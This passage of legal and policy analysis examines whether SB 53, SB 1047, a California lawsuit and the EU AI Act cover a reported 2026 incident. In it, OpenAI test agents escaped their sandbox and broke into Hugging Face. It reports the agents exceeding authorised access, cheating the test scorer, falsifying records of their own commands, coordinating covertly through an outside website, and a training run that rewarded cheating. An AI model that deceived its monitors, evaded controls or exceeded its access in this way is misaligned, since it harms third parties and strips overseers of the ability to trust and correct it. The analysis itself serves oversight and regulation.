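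The reporting duty also covers only frontier models, and CSIS counted only one OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, above the compute threshold as of May 2026. If the models in the attack were below the threshold, the law encouraged but did not require OpenAI to report, whatever the agents did.

### Did the agents deceive their developer?

Only the clause on deception could have required a report even if the attack caused no harm. Arnold and Llerena divide the clause into three elements and conclude that the attack might satisfy each but does not clearly satisfy all three.

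The model must first have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the agents had done this. The agents had got around restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

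The August investigation produced much stronger evidence of deception. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify, edit or delete the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records examined, agents had made it look as though they had run a different command from the real one. All the falsification was on a small scale.

OpenAI could still argue that the agents meant to deceive the scorer, not the people supervising them. A scorer awards marks, so it is arguably neither a control nor a form of monitoring. The barriers around the test were certainly controls, but the agents mostly defeated them by exploiting technical flaws, not by deceiving anyone. The state could reply that a person investigating an agent reads the same records as a scorer, so falsifying them undermines monitoring whatever the agent's purpose. This reply is convincing if "to subvert" refers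 to the effect of the deception, but less so if it refers to the aim.

The second element requires the deception to have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion appears only in the clause on deception, and "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore read it too broadly in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym measures hacking, and as Arnold and Llerena point out, nobody appears to have designed it to produce an attack on a real company. The exclusion would cover a test that gave agents a false record and a chance to hide it, but should not cover an ordinary hacking test in which agents begin to falsify records on their own.

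The third element, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena reason that almost every improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that an attack with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the element concerns risk, so the lack of serious harm doesn't settle whether it is met. Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack without human direction, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

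However, the wording favours OpenAI here, because the model must deceive its developer "in a manner that" demonstrates the increased risk. The break-in and the coordination were alarming, but the deception was minor, and a strict reader would ask what danger a few falsified commands revealed. A court might still look at the whole incident, since the falsified records came from the same effort to cheat. OpenAI therefore had a respectable but not overwhelming argument that it need not report.

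Arnold and Llerena identify a more basic fault in this clause. To decide whether an incident qualifies, someone must already know whether the model intended to deceive and how much the risk has grown, which is what a reporting system is supposed to help establish. The developer makes the first decision, usually within 15 days and with nobody checking it. In this case, the independent investigators first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company connected its agents to the attack.

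They propose that reporting should depend instead on how much an event would teach the government. An unexpected result, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure could each be enough to require a report. They would let a state agency refine these categories and investigate serious cases, and would allow less urgent reports to be filed at regular intervals. This rule would certainly have covered the Hugging Face attack. It could also produce a great many reports, since unexpected results are common in AI research, and the number would depend heavily on how the agency defined them.

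### OES's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of OES, told a hearing of the state Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the site that the state had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The reason is sound for ordinary cybersecurity incidents, such as the theft of an AI company's customer list, which SB 53 doesn't cover. But it doesn't settle this case, because the company's own models carried out the attack, and the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from control among the catastrophic risks it is meant to address. OES could have argued more narrowly that nobody was hurt and the evidence of deception was weak. The findings about falsified records were published 16 days after Snow spoke.

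Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OES can't easily find out, because it has no power to inspect developers.

A mandatory report would have added little here. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August, and by then the company had already published more than the form requires. A duty to report matters more for incidents a company would prefer to keep quiet. Mission Local says the law did not cover several other incidents in 2026, including ones at Anthropic and Meta and one in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. The public first learned of the German incident from Reuters in September.

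### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had "multiple state pathways" through which it could apply. Wiener was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in vindicating the bill, but its wording gives his claim considerable support.

The attack fits two kinds of incident on SB 1047's list: autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user", and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agents to break into test software, not into Hugging Face, and the controls meant to isolate the agents had failed in the spring and again in July. Neither description requires deception or an injury, and the bill's reporting rule had no exception for evaluations.

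OpenAI might have replied that it had requested hacking, but this argument is weak because a request to hack one target does not cover another. A better argument would have been that the incident didn't "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, because access to five datasets does not obviously point to mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The third element of SB 53's clause on deception poses much the same obstacle.

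This obstacle would have been smaller under SB 1047. The whole incident, including the coordination of 700 agents and the break-in at another company, would have counted as evidence of increased risk, whereas under SB 53 the deception itself must demonstrate that risk. The state could also have relied on SB 1047's clause about conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that did what the agents did would probably have broken the federal law against computer fraud. The Attorney General could have argued that the agents had shown the ability to commit such crimes and a tendency to do so without being asked, leaving only the size of the damage uncertain.

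The models might still have fallen below SB 1047's thresholds for computation or training cost, and a judge might have set a higher standard for "demonstrably" than the state wanted. Wiener is probably right that the incident would have been reportable if the models were large enough, but he states this more confidently than the bill's text justifies.

It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The shutdown duty would have made little difference, since OpenAI could stop the runs once it understood what was happening. OpenAI had trouble noticing the problem, and the bill did not require anyone to monitor a model continuously. The duty to assess a model before use did not apply to "reasonable evaluation". After the escapes in May and June, the Attorney General could have argued that restarting the tests was unreasonable, but only after the attack, unless somebody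 had told the state about the earlier escapes.

SB 1047's 72-hour reporting period could have started in late May, when an OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access. A report then might have brought in the state six weeks before the attack. But the team had seen only agents leaving notes and going online, which is far from demonstrating a risk of $500 million in damage, so this early report would have been the hardest to require even though it would have been the most useful.

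Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and measures against loss of control. An auditor who asked how OpenAI had responded to the escapes in May might have exposed the problem. But the audits would not have begun until 2026, so the first might not have been finished by July.

Newsom's office answered the criticism by pointing to SB 53, which it said the state had designed "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, told Mission Local they did not regret doing so. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he considers the cause of the incident. OpenAI's investigation partly supports his view of the cause, since it found that one training run had rewarded increasingly complex forms of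 cheating.

### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

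OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, so that a model couldn't get around a company's internal controls.

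The definition improves on SB 53's because it depends on what a model does rather than how many people it hurts, and it plainly covers the Hugging Face attack. The duty to monitor would also address the failure in this case. OpenAI had evidence of escaping agents from late May, but the people responding to the outage in July didn't know what it meant.

But OpenAI's definition was narrow. It would not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, because the target was not an outside organisation. It arguably would not cover an agent that deleted a stranger's files without reading them either, because nothing confidential would have leaked. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had demanded a simpler law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

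OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and it did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems and was suspicious of OpenAI's motives. He thought the new duties could protect OpenAI by imposing costs that younger competitors can't afford. OpenAI had made a similar point a year earlier, when it warned Newsom about the burden of state rules on early-stage companies.

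The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the legislature could apply the new duties only to large developers, as it did with SB 53's safety frameworks. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. According to The Next Web, Calvin mocked OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 but welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, and that it helped to hear it from OpenAI.

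The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and the legislature apparently didn't act on it. There were no reports of an amendment to SB 53 in September, and the recommendations Newsom's office published in November still left most stronger duties to new legislation.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta had meanwhile opened an investigation. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced that his office had served OpenAI with a formal demand for information on 30 September. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) then announced a lawsuit on 16 November accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public.

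The suit rests on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community, such as polluting a town's air. The state argues that OpenAI's tests are a nuisance because they endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

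The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, and press accounts of the suit describe the same two claims. The state is not presenting the case as an enforcement of SB 53, its frontier AI law. SB 53 could still play a part, because the state can use the Unfair Competition Law against a business practice that breaks another law.

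Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. The California Attorney General says OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. To penalise this under SB 53, however, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its published framework or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Under the general laws, it can also rely on promises made outside the framework and on risks that are less than catastrophic. OES's view that the attack was not reportable doesn't contradict the suit, because a practice can be unfair without causing a critical safety incident.

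The main factual dispute is whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's own publications support this argument. The company's technical report described several warning signs that it had missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI can answer that the people who restarted the tests didn't know what the team in May had seen. That may be true, but it is close to the lack of proper oversight that the state alleges.

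The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out that it had lost control of the agents. The California Attorney General says the company claims to have learned this only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. On either account, the agents had been outside their test environment for more than a week by the time OpenAI found out.

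According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The gap shows how much can remain unknown under SB 53, but not how serious the other cases were. The count might include both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that entered a government database. The state says it can't assess the other cases because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this alleged obstruction as a central part of the case.

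The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far higher if the court counted every customer a misleading statement had reached. The order matters more because it could require OpenAI, though no other developer, to isolate and monitor models under test, which SB 53 doesn't require.

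OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published investigations and stronger safeguards, and said the company would continue to work with the Attorney General's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

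The comparison with other companies has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, and METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, according to Johnson. It would be unfair if the company that published the most about its failures were the only one to face a penalty, and other developers might decide to publish less. But if every laboratory knew that models under test might escape, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack.

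## How the EU applied the AI Act to agent incidents in 2026

OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, although California's SB 53 did not require a report. The AI Act's reporting duty covers more kinds of harm than SB 53's, and the Commission can demand information and impose fines. But the attack happened during a test, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models being tested. By early December 2026, the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their agents but had not opened a formal investigation into either.

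### What a provider must report

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of top-tier models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. They must also report possible corrective measures and, where appropriate, inform national authorities, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal that quotes the provision.

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it causes one of several harms, even indirectly. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised. For example, the definition sets no minimum for property damage, whereas SB 53's clause on catastrophic harm counts only damage above $1 billion. The EU definition also includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, which SB 53 leaves out.

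The definition covers AI systems, but Article 55 regulates models. This difference matters little when a customer's agent causes the harm, because the agent is plainly a system. When a developer tests its own model, the software that connects the model to a command line would have to count as the system for the definition to apply.

Companies that signed the Code of Practice have accepted more exact rules. Under Commitment 9 of the Code's safety and security chapter, the deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm.

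| Harm | Named in Article 3(49)? | First report due within | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days | None reported |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights | No | 5 days | Fits |
| Death | Yes | 10 days | None reported |
| Serious harm to health | Yes | 15 days | None reported |
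| Infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days | Possible, if the agents obtained personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | 15 days | Doubtful |

If OpenAI became aware of the break-in on 20 July, when it connected its agents to Hugging Face, its first report was due by 25 July. A report under SB 53 would have been due ten days later.

The EU's reporting requirements are much more extensive than California's. The first report must describe the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence and the company's response. The provider must also record anything it doesn't yet know. The provider must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes a root cause analysis covering the inputs the model received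 and any safeguards that failed.

The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters to a company that may also be sued over the same event, though act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

### Which incidents reached the AI Office

Article 55 already applied in July 2026, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August, three weeks after the attack. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission can also order a provider to correct a failure or reduce a risk. It is unsettled whether the Commission could fine a company for conduct in July, before it had that power. The question would not arise if a company's failure to assess risks continued after 2 August.

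The AI Office has had to deal with at least four agent incidents, which reached it in different ways.

| Incident | What the agents did | What the company told the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke in and obtained private data | OpenAI reported it |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | OpenAI's agents targeted an online software registry | OpenAI filed no formal report |
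| A German-language website | OpenAI's agents used it as an improvised message board | OpenAI did not report it |
| Three outside organisations | An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access during testing | Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents |

The RubyGems case became public only in September, when independent security researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about security flaws. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

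Euractiv presents the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules, but it also says the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If OpenAI's account is right, the agents caused none of the harms listed in Article 3(49). Even if the researchers are right, a failed break-in might not qualify as a serious incident. The Code mentions near misses, but only as information to include in a report on a serious incident. A company could therefore leave failed break-ins unreported until one succeeded.

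Such early cases are often the most useful to a regulator. The May incidents came weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and a report about either might have led the AI Office to ask how OpenAI isolated its tests, though the Office could not yet have compelled an answer.

Companies have also been slow to tell outsiders about incidents elsewhere. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, says that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when a newspaper asked. OpenAI has since apologised to Australia, and in September it introduced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

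### The Commission's questions

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), says they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others.

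The Commission's questions became more specific in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. On security, the office asks whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

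The Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions cover much more than an incident report, which includes only what a company has decided is serious. They could also reveal cases like RubyGems, for which no formal report exists.

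On 9 October the Act's Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting on loss of control. The experts were concerned that leading laboratories had inadequate safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests, if necessary by evaluating models, removing them from the market and imposing fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to check providers' claims about computing power and test results.

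The Commission may open a formal investigation next. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a finding against either company.

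### Does the Act apply to an unreleased model?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The Act's text gives his view considerable support. Article 55 imposes duties on providers of GPAI models, meaning companies that place those models on the market. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that a model used solely for research, development or prototyping before release does not count as a GPAI model. Huxiu concludes from these definitions that lawmakers wrote the duties for finished models, so it is uncertain whether any apply to a dangerous model still being tested.

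The separate exemption for testing, in Article 2(8), also supports Scannell's position. A Commission official partly agreed, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

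The virus comparison is a reason Europeans might need protection, but it isn't evidence that the AI Act provides it. The official may be right that the exemption no longer applies after an escape, because nobody intended to test the agents on Hugging Face. But the Commission would still need a provision that brings the model within the Act, and a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone.

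Recital 97 supports a better argument, though the official did not cite it. Weil, another law firm, explains that a model used only inside a company is generally out of scope if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. OpenAI's agents obtained private data from Hugging Face. If the data concerned identifiable people, the Commission could argue that an internal model had affected their rights, without having to claim that the escape was a kind of release.

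This argument also has limits, because the wording seems meant for ordinary company processes, such as using a model to assess employees, and a recital can't override the Act's definition of a GPAI model. A court might therefore accept that internal use can affect people's rights and still hold that a model under research is outside the Act.

Apollo Research argues that the AI Act already covers much internal use. When a laboratory gives a model tools and permissions and puts the resulting agent to work, it has built the model into an AI system. Apollo Research reads Recital 97 as then treating the model as placed on the market, even if only the laboratory's staff can use it. The main exception, in Article 2(6), is for models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

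This reasoning applies better to an agent that writes a laboratory's code every day than to one that has only taken part in a hacking test. OpenAI described the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face as an "internal-only research model" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Apollo Research's argument might apply if OpenAI's staff were already using the model for their work, but the exemptions would be much harder to overcome if they were only testing it. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house.

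### Does it matter that a released model took part?

Some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. This strengthens the Commission's case, because Article 2(8) exempts only tests done before a model is on the market.

OpenAI could reply that it tested a different version, with weaker safeguards than the one it sells. The Code treats both as versions of the same model. That definition does not bind a court, but treating them as separate models would, oddly, let a company take a model outside the Act by removing the safeguards that made it fit for sale.

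Article 3(49) covers incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", so a model need not be the main cause. OpenAI could also argue that Sol's role was too small to matter, because the unreleased model did most of the damage. But if Sol's agents helped the others get in, the company would have to report their part in the attack. It would have a better defence if the others would have got in anyway.

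Sol's involvement could therefore support the conclusion of *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) that OpenAI's incident was reportable but future ones may not be. If only unreleased models had attacked Hugging Face, the Commission would have had to rely on its much weaker argument about escape. The AI Act would then protect least against models that may be more capable than any on sale and may have unfinished safeguards. Anthropic's case likewise depends on whether the model that entered the three organisations was already available in the EU.

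The Commission may not need to prove that the attack was a serious incident. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55's duty to assess systemic risks covers development and applies before any harm occurs. The AI Office could ask whether OpenAI had considered what Sol might do in a hacking test with a route to the internet. OpenAI's account of the warning signs it missed would be useful evidence.

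This looks like the Commission's most promising approach, at least for released models. It is less convincing for the research model, because a duty to assess Sol's risks does not obviously extend to all of the company's other models.

### Does a test in the United States count?

Where a company tests a model matters little if it sells the model in the EU. Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead signed the Code of Practice. OpenAI therefore can't avoid its duties as Sol's provider by testing the model on an American server.

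For an unreleased model, the Commission has to find another link to the EU. Apollo Research suggests that the Act can apply when someone in the EU uses the output of an internal AI system. That would cover a European office that relies on the work of an agent running in California. This reading is harder to apply to an attack, since the victims don't use the agent's output in any ordinary sense.

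The Commission official relied on the effects of the attack instead. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. This probably explains why the Commission asked both companies where their incidents had affected the EU. But effects within the EU do not answer Scannell's main objection that the Act regulates models after a company has placed them on the market. If the Commission relies on effects alone, its jurisdiction could also depend on chance, because the Act would cover an escaped agent only if the company it attacked had European customers.

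### Was the harm serious enough?

Even if the AI Act covers the models, OpenAI had a legal duty to report the attack only if it was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta think it arguably wasn't, because it did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. They cite Bastians and Herbosch in support, but Bastians and Herbosch say the incident was reportable.

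Fischer and Presta's view is weakest on fundamental rights, because EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and if these contained personal data, the break-in may have led to an infringement of data protection rules. Medical records might be enough to make the incident reportable, whereas publicly available photographs of street signs would raise no such issue.

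The Commission's simpler answer is that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. But Fischer and Presta point out that its guidance isn't binding, and the list in Article 3(49) doesn't mention such breaches. A court might treat a cyberattack as a way of causing harm that counts only if it leads to one of the harms on the list. OpenAI's decision to report doesn't settle the question, since a company may report out of caution.

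For OpenAI, the Code matters more in practice. Signatories have promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and one that breaks this promise can't rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has made no such promise. According to Huxiu, its Muse Spark model also broke into outside systems during an evaluation. In such a case, Meta could dispute the meaning of Article 3(49).

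The EU could remove much of this uncertainty by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to Article 3(49). Bringing unreleased models within the Act would require a separate change, either to the definition of a GPAI model or to Article 2(8).

### Groups of agents and the one-cause problem

Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for this duty on 26 September 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that one purpose of the duty is to warn authorities early about harmful patterns.

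*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft may not work for groups of agents because it assumes one system, one occurrence and one cause. One of the paper's examples is Germany's fuel market, where pricing programs reacted to each other until prices rose, although nobody had told them to coordinate. Each program may have worked as designed, so an investigator who checked them individually might find no malfunction. Another example is an attacker who divided a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude, none of which would clearly have been a reportable incident on its own.

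The Hugging Face attack shows how the problem can arise even within one company. The agents shared their findings, so one might have discovered a weakness, another written code to exploit it, and a third used the code on a server. If a company reported only on the agent that entered the server, the AI Office would learn little about how the attack came about.

The reporting rules for GPAI models handle this case somewhat better than the draft for high-risk systems. The Code requires an account of the whole chain of events, including indirect causes, and lets a provider group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. OpenAI also held the records of all its agents. If the agents had belonged to different providers, each could have described only its own part and might have concluded that it was harmless. The Code doesn't require providers to combine their records.

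The Commission could solve part of the problem by changing its guidance, without amending the Act. Article 3(49) includes harm that a system leads to indirectly, so the Commission could state that one system's contribution is enough even when no system caused the harm alone. It could also tell providers to treat a series of linked events as one incident. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want both kinds of harm expressly included.

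The Commission does not appear to have published the final guidance by early December 2026, so there is no sign that it has corrected this weakness. The guidance was expected to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027, which leaves time for changes. Even much better guidance would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems.

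Fernández Ashman and colleagues also criticise the draft for giving outsiders no clear way to report an incident. The AI Office has since opened several channels, which the European Commission describes in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. People who work with AI providers can report violations through a whistleblower tool, companies that build products on a model can report its provider, and anyone can complain about the provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. None of these channels clearly suits an independent researcher who finds another company's test agents on a public website, as happened with RubyGems.
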